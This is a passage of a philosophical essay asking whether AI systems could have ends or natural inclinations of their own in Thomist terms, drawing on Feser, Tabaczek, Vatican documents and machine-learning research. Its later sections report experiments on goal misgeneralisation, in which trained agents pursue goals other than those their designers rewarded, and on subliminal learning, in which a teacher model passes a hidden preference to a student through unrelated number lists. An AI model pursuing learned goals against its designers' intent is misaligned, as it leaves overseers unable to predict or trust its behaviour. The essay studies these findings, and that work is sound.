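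Coyne (2019), who takes an Aristotelian but not Thomist approach in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, thinks that cells of this kind have ends that are partly their own and partly imposed. He says the same of farm animals and genetically modified organisms. A reader of Feser's blog raised the similar case of *E. coli* modified to produce human insulin, and remarked that these bacteria, unlike Tarzan's vines, don't have to be redone.

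Bacteria modified to make insulin are like the vines. The insulin gene often sits on a small separate loop of DNA, and making insulin slows the bacterium's growth. Over many generations, bacteria that lose the loop tend to outgrow those that keep it, so manufacturers maintain conditions in which only the carriers thrive. A modified organism can therefore have both an intrinsic end, as when the bacterium feeds and divides for its own sake, and an extrinsic end, as when it makes insulin for people with diabetes. The two can conflict, as they do in the hammock.

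Nobody in these examples started from lifeless chemicals. Carreño, Badía and Moya (2026), in *The Origin of Life*, say that even optimistic researchers think a fully artificial cell is a long way off. As Thomists, they also think that lifeless matter can't produce life by its own power, because no cause can give more than it has. They propose that God continually raises matter's natural tendency to organise itself, so that it produces something greater than it could alone. Chemists who reproduced the right conditions might therefore obtain a living thing, much as the magician was supposed to obtain a frog. Carreño and colleagues say that such an organism would be artificial only in a derived sense, in that people had helped to produce it.

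Other Thomists disagree about whether lifeless causes need this special help. *Aristotelian-Thomistic Contribution* quotes one who argues that lifeless things with the power to produce life would already be alive. It also describes a proposal based on Feser's claim that whatever is in an effect must be in its total cause in some way. Many lifeless causes acting together might then supply what none of them has alone. These views differ about what it takes to produce a living thing, but they give no reason to think a cell from a laboratory would be less alive than one from a pond. The same article quotes a Thomist definition of life as action by which a thing perfects itself, and a cell that feeds and repairs itself does this wherever it came from.

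Being made by human beings doesn't by itself prevent a thing from having intrinsic ends. Even Marmodoro and Page, who give the most weight to how a thing came to be, count bread as a substance of a lesser kind. A Thomist who denies that a product such as a hammock or an AI system has ends of its own therefore has to point to something about the product itself, like parts that remain what they were before anyone put them together.

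## Why do most Thomists class AI systems with beds and clocks?

Most Thomists who write about AI think that an AI system has ends only in the way a bed or a clock does. They don't usually rest this on the fact that people made it. They rest it on what the system consists of and where its powers come from. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system consists of things that already have natures, such as silicon and copper.
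2. These things keep their natures when engineers put them together, so the system is an arrangement of many substances and not one substance.
3. Whatever the system does comes from the powers of its parts, together with what its designers and users intend.
4. Only a substance has ends of its own, because such ends follow from a substantial form.
5. So the ends of an AI system are extrinsic.

Feser lists computers among artifacts, and would say much the same of a computer as he says of Tarzan's hammock. But people's intentions matter more in a computer, because its output usually has a meaning. Feser builds on the philosopher John Searle's argument that nothing in a machine's physics makes it compute one thing rather than another. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a low voltage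 does. The wiring alone doesn't determine which of these the circuit computes, so people have to decide what the voltages stand for.

This seems right about meaning, but it doesn't apply to physical effects. If the circuit's output opens a valve, the valve opens no matter how anyone interprets the voltages. So a system that drives a car or runs a furnace has some powers that don't depend on interpretation, and a Thomist has to trace these powers to its parts.

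### How the versions differ

Writing for a Catholic audience, Flynn (2026) gives nearly the whole argument in one paragraph of *Can AI Become Just Like Man?*. He compares AI to a radio or a car and says that its unity comes from us. He thinks it reduces to its algorithms, parameters (the weights), hardware and training data, that nothing essentially new emerges at the level of the whole, and that strictly speaking there is no whole. Training data is an odd item on this list, because it shaped the weights but isn't part of the finished system.

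In *Hylomorphic Foundations of the Metaphysical Discontinuity Between Artificial Intelligence and Human Subjectivity* (*Studium*, Argentina, 2026), Ramos-Zaga describes AI systems as functional and modular. He says that their parts work together without forming one being, that their goals come from outside, and that they have no orientation toward their own good.

Ramos-Zaga adds to this standard argument that a thing without self-direction has no end of its own, and that a thing without an end of its own isn't fully a substance. Aquinas would reject the first claim, since his stone doesn't direct itself and still has an inclination of its own. The second claim reverses the standard argument, which infers the lack of intrinsic ends from the lack of a substantial form. A Thomist can argue in either direction, but arguing in both is circular. Ramos-Zaga's remark about modularity is therefore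 more useful to a Thomist than his remarks about ends, because we can check it without first deciding what ends the system has.

He even says that a copy of an organism with all its observable properties would still lack the inner principle that makes a thing alive. If so, there could be no evidence that a made thing is alive, and it is hard to see how we know that an ordinary frog has this principle.

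Mariusz Tabaczek, who teaches at the Pontifical University of Saint Thomas Aquinas in Rome, grants AI more than the others do. His *Virtuous AI?* (2024) asks whether a machine could have virtues. He starts from a thin definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, so that the agent grows more perfect. His example is a program that corrects text, which begins with a dictionary, then starts to recognise words the dictionary lacks, and then picks up patterns in irregular verbs. The program has acquired a disposition that improves its work, and Tabaczek thinks such a disposition might even be an irreducible feature of the system.

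He denies that AI could have virtues in the full human sense. For Aquinas, these virtues involve an understanding of first principles, and the moral virtues also involve the emotions. But he is willing to speak of "machine" virtues. A medical system that takes in a patient's history and chooses treatments well, for example, might have machine prudence. The term is generous but concedes fairly little, because the good at stake is the patient's, and the system's accuracy is more like a knife's sharpness than like courage.

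Tabaczek classes AI systems as "sophisticated aggregates of parts" whose unity is accidental. He allows that their new dispositions might amount to a rudimentary form of Aristotelian teleology, but he still calls their goals extrinsic, because the dispositions depend on purposes that engineers introduced and because the systems are aggregates. The first reason isn't enough on its own, since on Aquinas's view an oak's ends also depend on its maker. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the systems are aggregates.

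Tabaczek calls the goal-directedness of AI "teleonomy", a biologist's term for behaviour directed by a program. The term is awkward for him because Ernst Mayr, who favoured it, applied it to living things and their genes. In a passage Tabaczek quotes, Mayr wrote that such behaviour is no more and no less purposive than a computer's. If running on a program made a thing's ends extrinsic, an oak's growth would have an extrinsic end too.

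Earlier in his paper, Tabaczek remarks that if appetite means an inclination to what accords with a thing's nature, we could attribute it to inanimate objects, "including AI," but he doesn't develop the point. He may mean only that the silicon has inclinations, as the iron in a knife does. If he means that the system as a whole has them, the remark is hard to reconcile with his view that its goals are accidental.

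### What the Church documents assert

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture, also says that we should see AI as "a product of" human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It calls AI "a tool, not a person" and says that people design these systems and determine what they are for. Like anything people create, AI can serve good or bad ends.

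The Vatican addresses the ends of AI most directly in a discussion of responsibility. It grants that AI systems may learn without supervision and take paths nobody can reconstruct, but says that "they ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them." It then admits that people may become less able to keep these systems serving human purposes as they learn more independently.

This does not go as far as the Thomists' conclusion. The passage concerns who assigned the goals and contains nothing about substantial or accidental forms. In Aquinas's account, God assigned the stone its end, and the end is still the stone's own, so a Catholic could accept the whole passage and still wonder whether a goal that people assign can become a machine's own. The word "ultimately" also leaves room for goals that nobody assigned directly. A program built to win at chess will defend its queen, though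 nobody told it to, and we can call that a means to the assigned goal. It is less clear what to call a goal that a system picks up by accident in training.

Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. He signed *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Vatican, 2026) on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. Its stated subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", so it focuses on the people AI affects.

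### A separate argument about understanding

Much of what Thomists write about AI concerns a different question, whether machines can think. Feser's *Immortal Souls* (2024), a defence of the Thomist view of human nature, denies that the mind is a kind of computer. Flynn borrows Feser's example of a triangle on a blackboard, which might stand for triangles in general, for isosceles triangles, or for a forgotten pop band called Triangle. Nothing in the chalk determines which. But when we think of triangularity, our thought is exact, so Feser concludes that thinking can't be a purely physical process. If AI is purely physical, then it doesn't think, however well it imitates thinking. Flynn also borrows Feser's comparison with stage effects, in which technology isn't magic even if we can't tell the difference.

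Klima (2025) similarly argues in a lecture that people form universal concepts by an immaterial power, which separates human intelligence from any artificial kind. In the Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on Artificial Intelligence*, a group that combines Aquinas with Heidegger uses cars to make the same point. Someone who knows how a car works knows principles that hold for both a Toyota and a Ford, rather than facts about one particular car. Lazzari (2024), in *AI/ML Chatbots’ Souls, or Transformers*, considers whether a chatbot's command of language could be evidence of an immaterial soul.

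If all these arguments succeeded, they would show that AI has no intellect and therefore no will, since Aquinas defines the will as the appetite that follows understanding. They would still leave open whether AI has a natural appetite, which Aquinas attributes even to stones.

In the triangle example, physical facts can't determine what a mark means. Feser needs this indeterminacy to be limited to meaning, because he holds that the phosphorus in a match head is directed toward flame and not toward frost, without anyone having to interpret it. So he can't accept an extension of the example on which physical facts may also fail to determine what a machine tends toward.

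The two arguments are easy to confuse because the same people make both, usually on the same page. Flynn at least separates them, giving "man is a substance" as one contrast with AI, and thinking and willing as others. Only the point about substance bears on whether an AI system could have a natural appetite.

### Does anything new arise in the whole?

Flynn's claim that nothing essentially new emerges in an AI system sounds strange given what these systems do. Current models can do things no transistor can, such as writing working software and solving mathematical problems without being given the answers. The Vatican itself says that AI offers solutions its programmers didn't foresee.

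But "new" can mean several things here, and a small example helps to separate them. A neural network consists of simple units. Each multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant, and applies a simple function f to the total:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and y is the output. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

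With this choice of f, no single unit can take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and give 1 only when exactly one of them is 1, whatever weights we pick, but three units can. Unit A adds the inputs, unit B adds them and subtracts 1, and the last unit takes A's result and subtracts twice B's. If one input is 1, A gives 1 and B gives 0, so the answer is 1. If both are 1, A gives 2 and B gives 1, so the answer is 0. If both are 0, all three units give 0.

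Together, then, the three units have a power that none of them has alone, and anyone can see exactly why. Large models work by much the same arithmetic. A model with a hundred billion weights needs roughly two hundred billion multiplications and additions to produce each short piece of text. A person doing one of these a second would take over six thousand years, but could in principle get the same result.

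Flynn could say he means only that the powers of the whole follow from the parts and their arrangement, as the hollow ball's rising follows from its weight and size. That claim is defensible, and impressive results don't refute it. However, it no longer separates machines from natural things as cleanly as he wants. Many biologists expect that a complete enough account of a dog's cells would explain what the dog does. A Thomist who denies this needs some reason other than that the dog has abilities its cells lack.

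Thomists also disagree about emergence in AI. The Lyceum Institute urges extreme scepticism about talk of intelligence "emerging" from AI because people often use the word in place of an explanation, which is a fair complaint about some of the literature. Tabaczek allows that a trained system might have irreducible features. If it does, it passes the test that Feser uses to show that a vine has a substantial form. Tabaczek would then have to say that a mere aggregate can have irreducible powers, and Feser would need a different test. The standard argument works better without Tabaczek's concession.

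### Silicon, hearts and bread

The Thomists have a stronger case for their remaining claim, that an AI system isn't one thing, because silicon and copper stay what they are inside the machine.

Flynn uses organs to explain the contrast. A heart is a heart only within the circulation it serves, and cells are muscle or liver only through their place in the body. As he states it, though, machines would also pass this test, because their parts commonly have a role only within a whole. A wheel is an escapement wheel only in a clock. A single weight in a neural network, say 0.037, does nothing recognisable on its own, and its contribution depends on millions of others.

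Flynn needs Aristotle's stronger point about the dead hand, that a living part loses its nature when it leaves the body. This is nearly true. Surgeons can keep a heart on ice for some hours and set it beating in another person, so the loss isn't immediate. But a heart left on a table soon decays, while a wheel left there is fine for a century. The difference is real, though less sharp than Thomists suggest, and every computer now in use is like the wheel in this respect.

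Clemens Cavallin, a scholar of religion in Norway, thinks there could be an AI system that didn't belong with beds and clocks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture* (2023), he treats an AI system as a work of art in the broad old sense, which covers carpentry as well as painting, and agrees that such works are normally only arrangements. But drawing on Rota's reading of Aquinas on bread, he concludes that people could make an AI system that was a substance, if its structure came from the natural processes of its parts, as a loaf's does in the oven. The parts would have to lose their own forms, as hydrogen and oxygen do in water. He suggests organic or quantum computers as possible cases.

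Feser could accept Cavallin's conditional conclusion, since he already allows that water made in a laboratory is a substance. It is less clear whether Cavallin's examples meet the condition. Parts of a quantum computer can share a joint state that isn't a combination of their separate states, which is at least a stronger kind of unity than solder provides. But the joint state usually lasts a small fraction of a second, and only while engineers keep the apparatus cold and shielded. A computer that used living nerve cells would raise the same doubt as the xenobots.

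A computer also doesn't become a substance just because natural processes helped produce it. Makers of ordinary chips grow silicon crystals from a melt and bake other elements into them at around a thousand degrees. By Rota's standard, the crystal may well be a substance that art helped to produce. But the computer would still be an artifact made from that crystal, as a pot is made from clay.

*AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, a bolder Aristotelian essay in the American journal *The New Atlantis*, describes a colony of robots that mines asteroids, builds new robots from what it finds, founds further colonies and after some decades exceeds its designers' expectations. Drawing on Aquinas's imaginary shipbuilder, the essay suggests that people might one day achieve something of the kind. It also grants that chairs, screwdrivers and self-driving cars have only the functions we impose on them, so it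 does not challenge the standard argument about present machines.

### What would have the appetite?

An appetite has to belong to something. It is easy to say what that is for a dog, but for an AI system there are at least four candidates, and people who ask what "the AI" wants often shift from one to another.

The chips have inclinations too, in Aquinas's sense, since they conduct and give off heat, but they do this whatever they are running. The same chips can answer questions about tax law at noon and forecast the weather at one o'clock, so an appetite that belonged to the chips could hardly be an appetite of the AI system as such. Similarly, a knife's tendency to fall belongs to its iron rather than to the knife as such.

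The stored weights are specific to the system, and people usually mean the weights when they say that a company has released a model. But a file on a disk does nothing, and it can be copied to a thousand places without creating a thousand different models. In this last respect the weights are more like a form than like a thing that has a form, and for Aquinas a form doesn't act by itself.

The character that a chatbot presents to users may have a name, a manner and what look like preferences. Yet the same weights will present a patient tutor or a foul-tempered pirate if someone asks for one. An actor can likewise play Hamlet without wanting revenge. Developers do train models to return to one character by default, and a stable default is more than a temporary role. Even so, Aquinas would count such a settled disposition as a quality, and a quality must belong to something. The character might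 show how a system is inclined without being the thing that has the inclination.

A running copy, meaning the weights loaded into particular chips and in use, seems the best of the four. It is a particular thing and does what is distinctive of the system, but its boundaries are unclear. Engineers often split one copy across many chips. The same copy may process dozens of strangers' conversations in a single pass, and a conversation that starts on one machine can continue on another if the text so far is transferred. Stopping a copy for a month and restarting it makes no difference to what it produces. The number of copies running at a given time depends largely on how the engineers choose to count them.

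A Thomist will take this as support for the view that no single thing is there. It is some support, but being easy to divide or copy doesn't rule out being a substance. Aristotle knew that some insects go on living after being cut in two, and he didn't deny that an insect is one thing before the cut. A gardener can grow ten willows from cuttings of one. The difference is that each willow cutting makes itself whole again by growing the roots it is missing, whereas a running copy that loses a chip needs a technician, or software that somebody wrote, to replace it.

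It is also unclear how much unity a natural appetite requires. Thomists say that stones tend downward and that water tends to flow, and they don't first settle how many substances are in a bucket of water. So unclear boundaries alone can't rule out a natural appetite in a running copy of an AI system. A Thomist could reply that water, however we count it, is water all the way through, while the copy is silicon, copper and electric charge. The argument then returns to whether anything that happens to these materials in training could give the system a tendency that they don't already have.

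## Does learning give a system an inclination of its own?

Engineers usually set a neural network's weights to random numbers and then let a training program adjust them, so no person chooses the final values that determine the system's behaviour. If anything could give silicon and copper a tendency they don't already have, it would probably be training.

### How training changes a weight

Take a network with a single weight, w. It multiplies its input x by w and gives the result as its output. If the right output is y, the training program can measure the error with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse:

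L = (wx − y)²

The program then works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. Here it is 2x(wx − y). The program moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y)

The 0.1 is the step size, which the engineers choose. Suppose x and y are both 1 and w starts at 0. The gradient is −2, so w rises to 0.2. The gradient is now −1.6, so w rises to 0.36. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, and after twenty steps w is about 0.99.

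When the engineers switch the training program off, the weight stays in memory. If someone enters 3, the network outputs about 2.97, although 3 was not in its training data. A large model has billions of weights, and the program computes a gradient for each, but the steps are of the same kind.

The weight itself has no tendency toward 1. If the engineers stop training early, when the weight is at 0.36, it stays there. Training leaves the network with a disposition to turn certain inputs into certain outputs. So if training creates an inclination, it is an inclination to behave in a certain way, not to lower the loss.

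In this example the training program is given the right answer, which makes it supervised learning. In reinforcement learning the program receives only a reward, a number that scores what happened, and has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Suppose the last move in a game earns 10 points, the earlier moves earn nothing, and the program reduces a reward's value by 10% for each move of delay. The estimates settle at 10 for the last move, 9 for the one before it and 8.1 for the one before that. The system therefore comes to favour moves that earn nothing themselves because they lead to a later reward.

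### The case for saying yes

In *Question Twenty-Two*, Aquinas tests whether an inclination is natural by asking whether it follows from a form in the thing, as the stone's does and the arrow's does not. Thomists who write about AI don't seem to have applied this test to training, so we have to apply it ourselves.

A remote-controlled toy car is like the arrow, but a trained network seems more like the stone. After training ends, the network still responds in its characteristic way without engineers directing it, because of the weights that training left in it. Its need for electricity and an input doesn't count against this, since a match also needs to be struck before it burns.

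One experiment seems to show both kinds of direction in the same system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that had to reach a goal named in its prompt. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the key still systematically influenced what the model did. They conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instruction. The instruction is like the archer's aim, because a user supplies it for one occasion. If the conjecture is right, the model was drawn to keys before anyone gave it a task.

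Training also looks a little like Aquinas's timbers that move themselves into the form of a ship, since the network arrives at a form that nobody designed in detail. But a separate program moved the weight in the example from 0 to 0.2, so the comparison is good only if we count the training program as part of the system. The stone is a good comparison for the trained network by itself.

Butlin argues, without using the idea of form, that machines can have goals. Many philosophers of biology think the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. Butlin argues that learning can also give a system functions, since training preserves the weights that have the right effects. An image classifier gets a function in this way but not a goal, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A system that learns to play video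 games by reinforcement does get a goal, because it learned to make moves for what they lead to. On Butlin's view, this system is an agent in a minimal sense, even after engineers have frozen its weights. Language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, but many chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, so this exclusion may not apply to them.

Butlin takes the requirement of learning from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who thought that a thing acts only if learning, and not a designer, connected its inner states to its behaviour. On this view, a thermostat doesn't act, because an engineer made the connection. Butlin notes that Dretske therefore thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, since nothing artificial is a product of learning. Trained networks are a problem for that conclusion because they are products of both engineering and learning.

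Aquinas would have to disagree with Butlin about one case. Suppose engineers train one network by reinforcement, then train a second to copy the first's behaviour by supervised learning. Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only the first has the right kind of history. For Aquinas, an inclination follows from the form a thing has now, so if both networks ended up with the same weights, he could hardly grant an inclination to one and deny it to the other. His test therefore excludes fewer machines than Butlin's in this respect.

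### When the learned goal differs from the intended one

Experiments since 2021 have shown that trained systems do not always pursue exactly what their designers wanted, which makes it harder for a Thomist to say that the direction belonged to the designers.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation: a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one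 rewarded in training.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit a coin by luck, so the raw scores can be misleading. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A network with two weights shows how a goal can go wrong in this way. One weight multiplies an input that is 1 when a coin is present, the other multiplies an input that is 1 when the end of the level is near, and the network adds the results. In training, the coin and the end always appear together and the right answer is always 1, so any two weights that sum to 1 give a loss of zero. If both weights start at 0, training takes them to 0.5 each. If they start at 0 for the coin and 0.8 for the end, training takes them to 0.1 and 0.9. The second network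 has learned the training task perfectly, but it outputs only 0.1 when a coin appears in the middle of a level.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a more general proof that training which is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in new conditions. Removing the ambiguity helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

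Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the end wall. They replaced the wall with one the agent could pass through. The agent reached it 114 times and kept running to the right every time. But the system's critic, the component that estimates how well things are going during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just short of the wall. The critic and the component that chose the agent's actions had learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. A Thomist could cite this as a sign that the system isn't one thing, although engineers can discard the critic once training is over.

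The permeable wall also makes it harder to call the behaviour an inclination to an end. Aquinas says that the same nature by which a thing tends to its end makes it rest there, as earth moves down and then stays put. The agent didn't stop at the wall, so "moving right" may describe what it does without naming an end it could reach. This objection isn't decisive, since Aquinas also believed that the heavenly bodies move naturally without tending to rest in any particular place.

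Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for something more like a set of preferences than a habit of pressing one button. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one object and then a second. The researchers then put 108 agents in mazes that contained two objects each, using 276 different pairs and running each pair 100 times.

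Training had not settled which object an agent should choose in most of these pairs, so the agents might have behaved erratically. Brown and Young tested whether their choices fitted a single scale of preference, on which each object has a score and the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in the rest. About 90% of the predictions were correct. Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted through the second stage, even when the second object had none of the features involved. The order of the two stages sometimes made a large difference to an individual agent, but it explained only a small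 part of the variation across all agents. The study used one type of network and one training method, with one random starting point per agent, and its mazes are very different from ordinary life.

Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a different maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In both studies the researchers rewarded a colour and a shape together, and the network's design and training determined which had more influence on the agent's choices.

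These results support one part of the comparison with the stone. Such an agent's tendencies depend on the form that training gave it, and its designers may have to run experiments to discover them.

### Whose purpose does the system have?

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) need an account of purpose because they think the meaning of an AI system's output may depend partly on what the output is for. They list three possible sources of that purpose without choosing between them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the aims of the people and the AI taken together as one larger system.

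Most Thomists would choose the designers' intentions. Those correctly identify what the CoinRun agent was for, which was getting coins, but not what it tended to do. Aquinas held that whatever another directs is inclined to what the director intends. This is safe to say of God, who on Aquinas's view can't fail to produce the inclination he intends, but human trainers can fail.

Cappelen and Dever tell a story about a bank that shows how little a designer can end up knowing about what her program does. A programmer trains a program to spot loans that customers won't repay. Next she trains it to minimise the money lost, so that large loans count for more than small ones. Finally she uses only the overall state of the bank's finances as feedback. Profits rise, but when the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an application, the programmer no longer knows.

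She could answer that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. Cappelen and Dever think this would miss the point. If the bank hired a human adviser and he gave that answer, we would suspect him of hiding his method. The bank's goal explains why he looks for a certain feature, but it isn't that feature. Similarly, we can agree with Thomists that the designers' end explains why a system has its inclination without agreeing that it determines what the inclination is toward.

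Treating the people and the AI as one larger system works fairly well for the bank, because its program has a place in a lending business. It also fits Aquinas's remark that an artifact's end includes its user. It doesn't help with the agent that runs past the coin, because nobody has a use for that behavior. The remaining option depends on whether anything counts as survival for a program, and therefore on whether the program has a good of its own.

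### Are the weights still only an arrangement?

A Thomist can accept the experimental results and reply that training is just an elaborate kind of carpentry, since silicon is no more directed toward earning reward than wood is toward giving someone a night's sleep. Fourie (2025) defends a view of this kind on Aristotelian grounds in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, which describes AI systems as layered artifacts. The hardware is the matter of a computing system, which is the matter of a trained model, which is the matter of the service that people use. Makers and users can impose a different end at each layer, and these ends may conflict. Fourie grants that such systems can modify themselves but holds that they do so within ends imposed from outside.

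Physically, a stored weight is a pattern of electric charge or something similar, and training rearranges such patterns without adding any new kind of material. Aquinas says that artificial forms are nothing but composition, order and shape, and a set of weights seems to be composition and order.

But Aquinas also recognises accidental forms that still incline the thing that has them, and habits are the best examples. Tabaczek points out that habits reverse the usual order, in which a thing acts as it does because of what it is. A person acquires a virtue by repeatedly acting well. The virtue is an accident, since learning patience doesn't make someone a new substance. Yet Tabaczek reports that Aquinas regards a virtue such as prudence as a "quasi-natural inclination", a kind of second nature. So a Thomist can't deny that a trained network has an inclination just because its weights are accidental.

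A Thomist could answer that a habit improves a power that a substance already has. Someone who learns the cello already has hands, hearing and a will. Before training, a network has random weights and does nothing in particular, so there seems to be no power for training to improve. This is a better reply than saying that the weights are an arrangement. However, it assumes that the network isn't a substance with powers of its own. That assumption depends on the standard argument about silicon and copper, which learning neither strengthens nor weakens.

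### Does the system learn, or does something happen to it?

Thomists can also object that "learning" is a misleading word, because an outside optimiser, the program that computes the gradients, changes the weights, and the network only undergoes the change. The single weight that went from 0 to 0.36 fits this description well.

However, the stone didn't give itself heaviness either. If an inclination can't come from an outside source, Aquinas's main example fails too. A Thomist therefore needs to identify some difference between what the optimiser does to a network and what makes a stone heavy.

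The most promising difference is in what the material has a natural potential to become. Aquinas thought that a change with an outside cause can still be natural if the thing has such a potential for it. But a memory cell that holds 0.36 could just as easily hold 0.99 or −5. Cappelen and Dever similarly observe that the network behind SmartCredit, their imaginary program for rating borrowers, could have ended up predicting people's political affiliation or favourite films if it had been given other training data. An acorn can only become an oak, but no particular set of weights seems to be the completion of an untrained network.

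This is a good argument, though networks aren't equally ready for everything. Brown and Young's agents learned to value crosses more readily than other shapes, and black less readily than other colours, because of how that type of network processes images. This is a kind of readiness, but it comes from a design that engineers chose, so a Thomist could compare it to a carpenter's choice of soft pine, which is easier to carve.

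Training a network also differs from training an animal, which already has appetites that training can redirect. Cappelen and Dever mention wasps that people train to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar. The trainers give the wasp a new target, but this works only because it already seeks sugar. Textbooks give reward the role of the sugar, but an untrained network has no appetite for reward, which is only a number that determines how the optimiser will change the weights.

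That seems to me a strong reason not to think of training as a kind of education.

 It doesn't show that the trained network lacks an inclination, though, because the stone had no earlier appetite either.

Some systems take part in their own training, for example by scoring their own answers. Cappelen and Dever imagine a version of the bank's program that changes its own scoring method, following a higher rule that the programmers gave it. A Thomist can compare such a system to Aristotle's doctor who heals himself, because in both cases the source of the change is inside the thing that changes, but only by coincidence.

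An optimiser and the network it trains are separate things, as a doctor and a patient usually are. The same optimiser can train thousands of different networks, and a finished network runs without one. So the comparison to a doctor treating himself fits systems of this kind. It would fit less well if a machine couldn't work without continually adjusting itself, and the same were true of every machine of its kind. That would be more like a cut healing. The Thomist could still object that programmers wrote the machine's highest rule, but an oak didn't write the rules of its own growth either.

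### Accident, malfunction or a new nature?

A Thomist may call a system's departure from its designers' aim an accident. Fourie explains unplanned goals in two ways. Some are necessary means to the end that people imposed. Others arise when training, users' requests and the system's surroundings interact in a way that nobody intended, much like chance events in Aristotle.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments seems to involve the necessary means that Fourie has in mind. An agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys were necessary for the imposed end, but the agent kept collecting them when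 it already had enough.

Such results are harder to call chance, because Langosco and colleagues got the same misdirected behaviour when they repeated the training from different random starting points, and Aquinas held that chance results are rare. The behaviour was accidental relative to what the designers wanted, but it need not have been accidental relative to the network.

"Malfunction" fits better, because the agent fails by the standard of the task its designers set. Still, the CoinRun agent isn't much like a broken machine, since it jumps and dodges as well as before and only its destination is wrong.

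The Thomist has a good answer to this. A clock that gains four minutes a day also reliably departs from its maker's aim, but nobody thinks it has an aim of its own. Unlike the clock, which can't adjust to anything, the agent finds its way through levels it has never encountered. But a homing missile adjusts too, and if someone programs it with the wrong target, it will track that target just as well. So a departure from the designers' aim shows only that the system's direction now depends on its internal state rather than on what its designers wanted, not that the system has acquired a new nature.

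Whether that is enough for a natural inclination depends on which of Aquinas's two accounts we use. A trained network appears to meet the standard of *Question Twenty-Two*, if we can treat it as a single thing. By the stricter standard of the *Summa*, training is like stroking a needle with a magnet, and the tendency it produces is closer to the arrow's flight than to a natural inclination.

### Burying a model

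Antiphon's test is to imagine burying an artifact and consider what would come up if it gained the power to grow. If we buried a server, its steel would rust and its copper would turn green. Fourie makes the same point about AI hardware in general, which degrades according to its materials. The weights would probably be lost early. Flash memory, for example, stores numbers as trapped electric charge, which leaks away over the years, while the silicon lasts far longer. Judged by what survives, the weights correspond to the bed and the silicon to the wood.

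The test of generation is more interesting, because models can pass on some of their traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect also occurs when they retrain the whole network.

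Tang and colleagues measured how the effect depends on how similar the two models are. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of the students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did. The typical rise in preference among these students was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and their original training data came in a different order, the share fell to 19% and the typical rise to 0.8 points.

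This seems to be the reverse of Antiphon's bed, which he thought would pass on its wood and not its arrangement if it sprouted. A teacher model passes on part of its arrangement and none of its material, since the student can run on different chips. The effect is also strongest between models of the same kind, which might remind an Aristotelian of man coming from man.

The resemblance to generation is limited. The student was already a complete model before it was trained on the numbers, so acquiring the preference is more like picking up an accent than being born. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred as often as the teacher's did. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. If the frequencies alone can produce much of the effect, the teacher's role is hardly like that of a parent.

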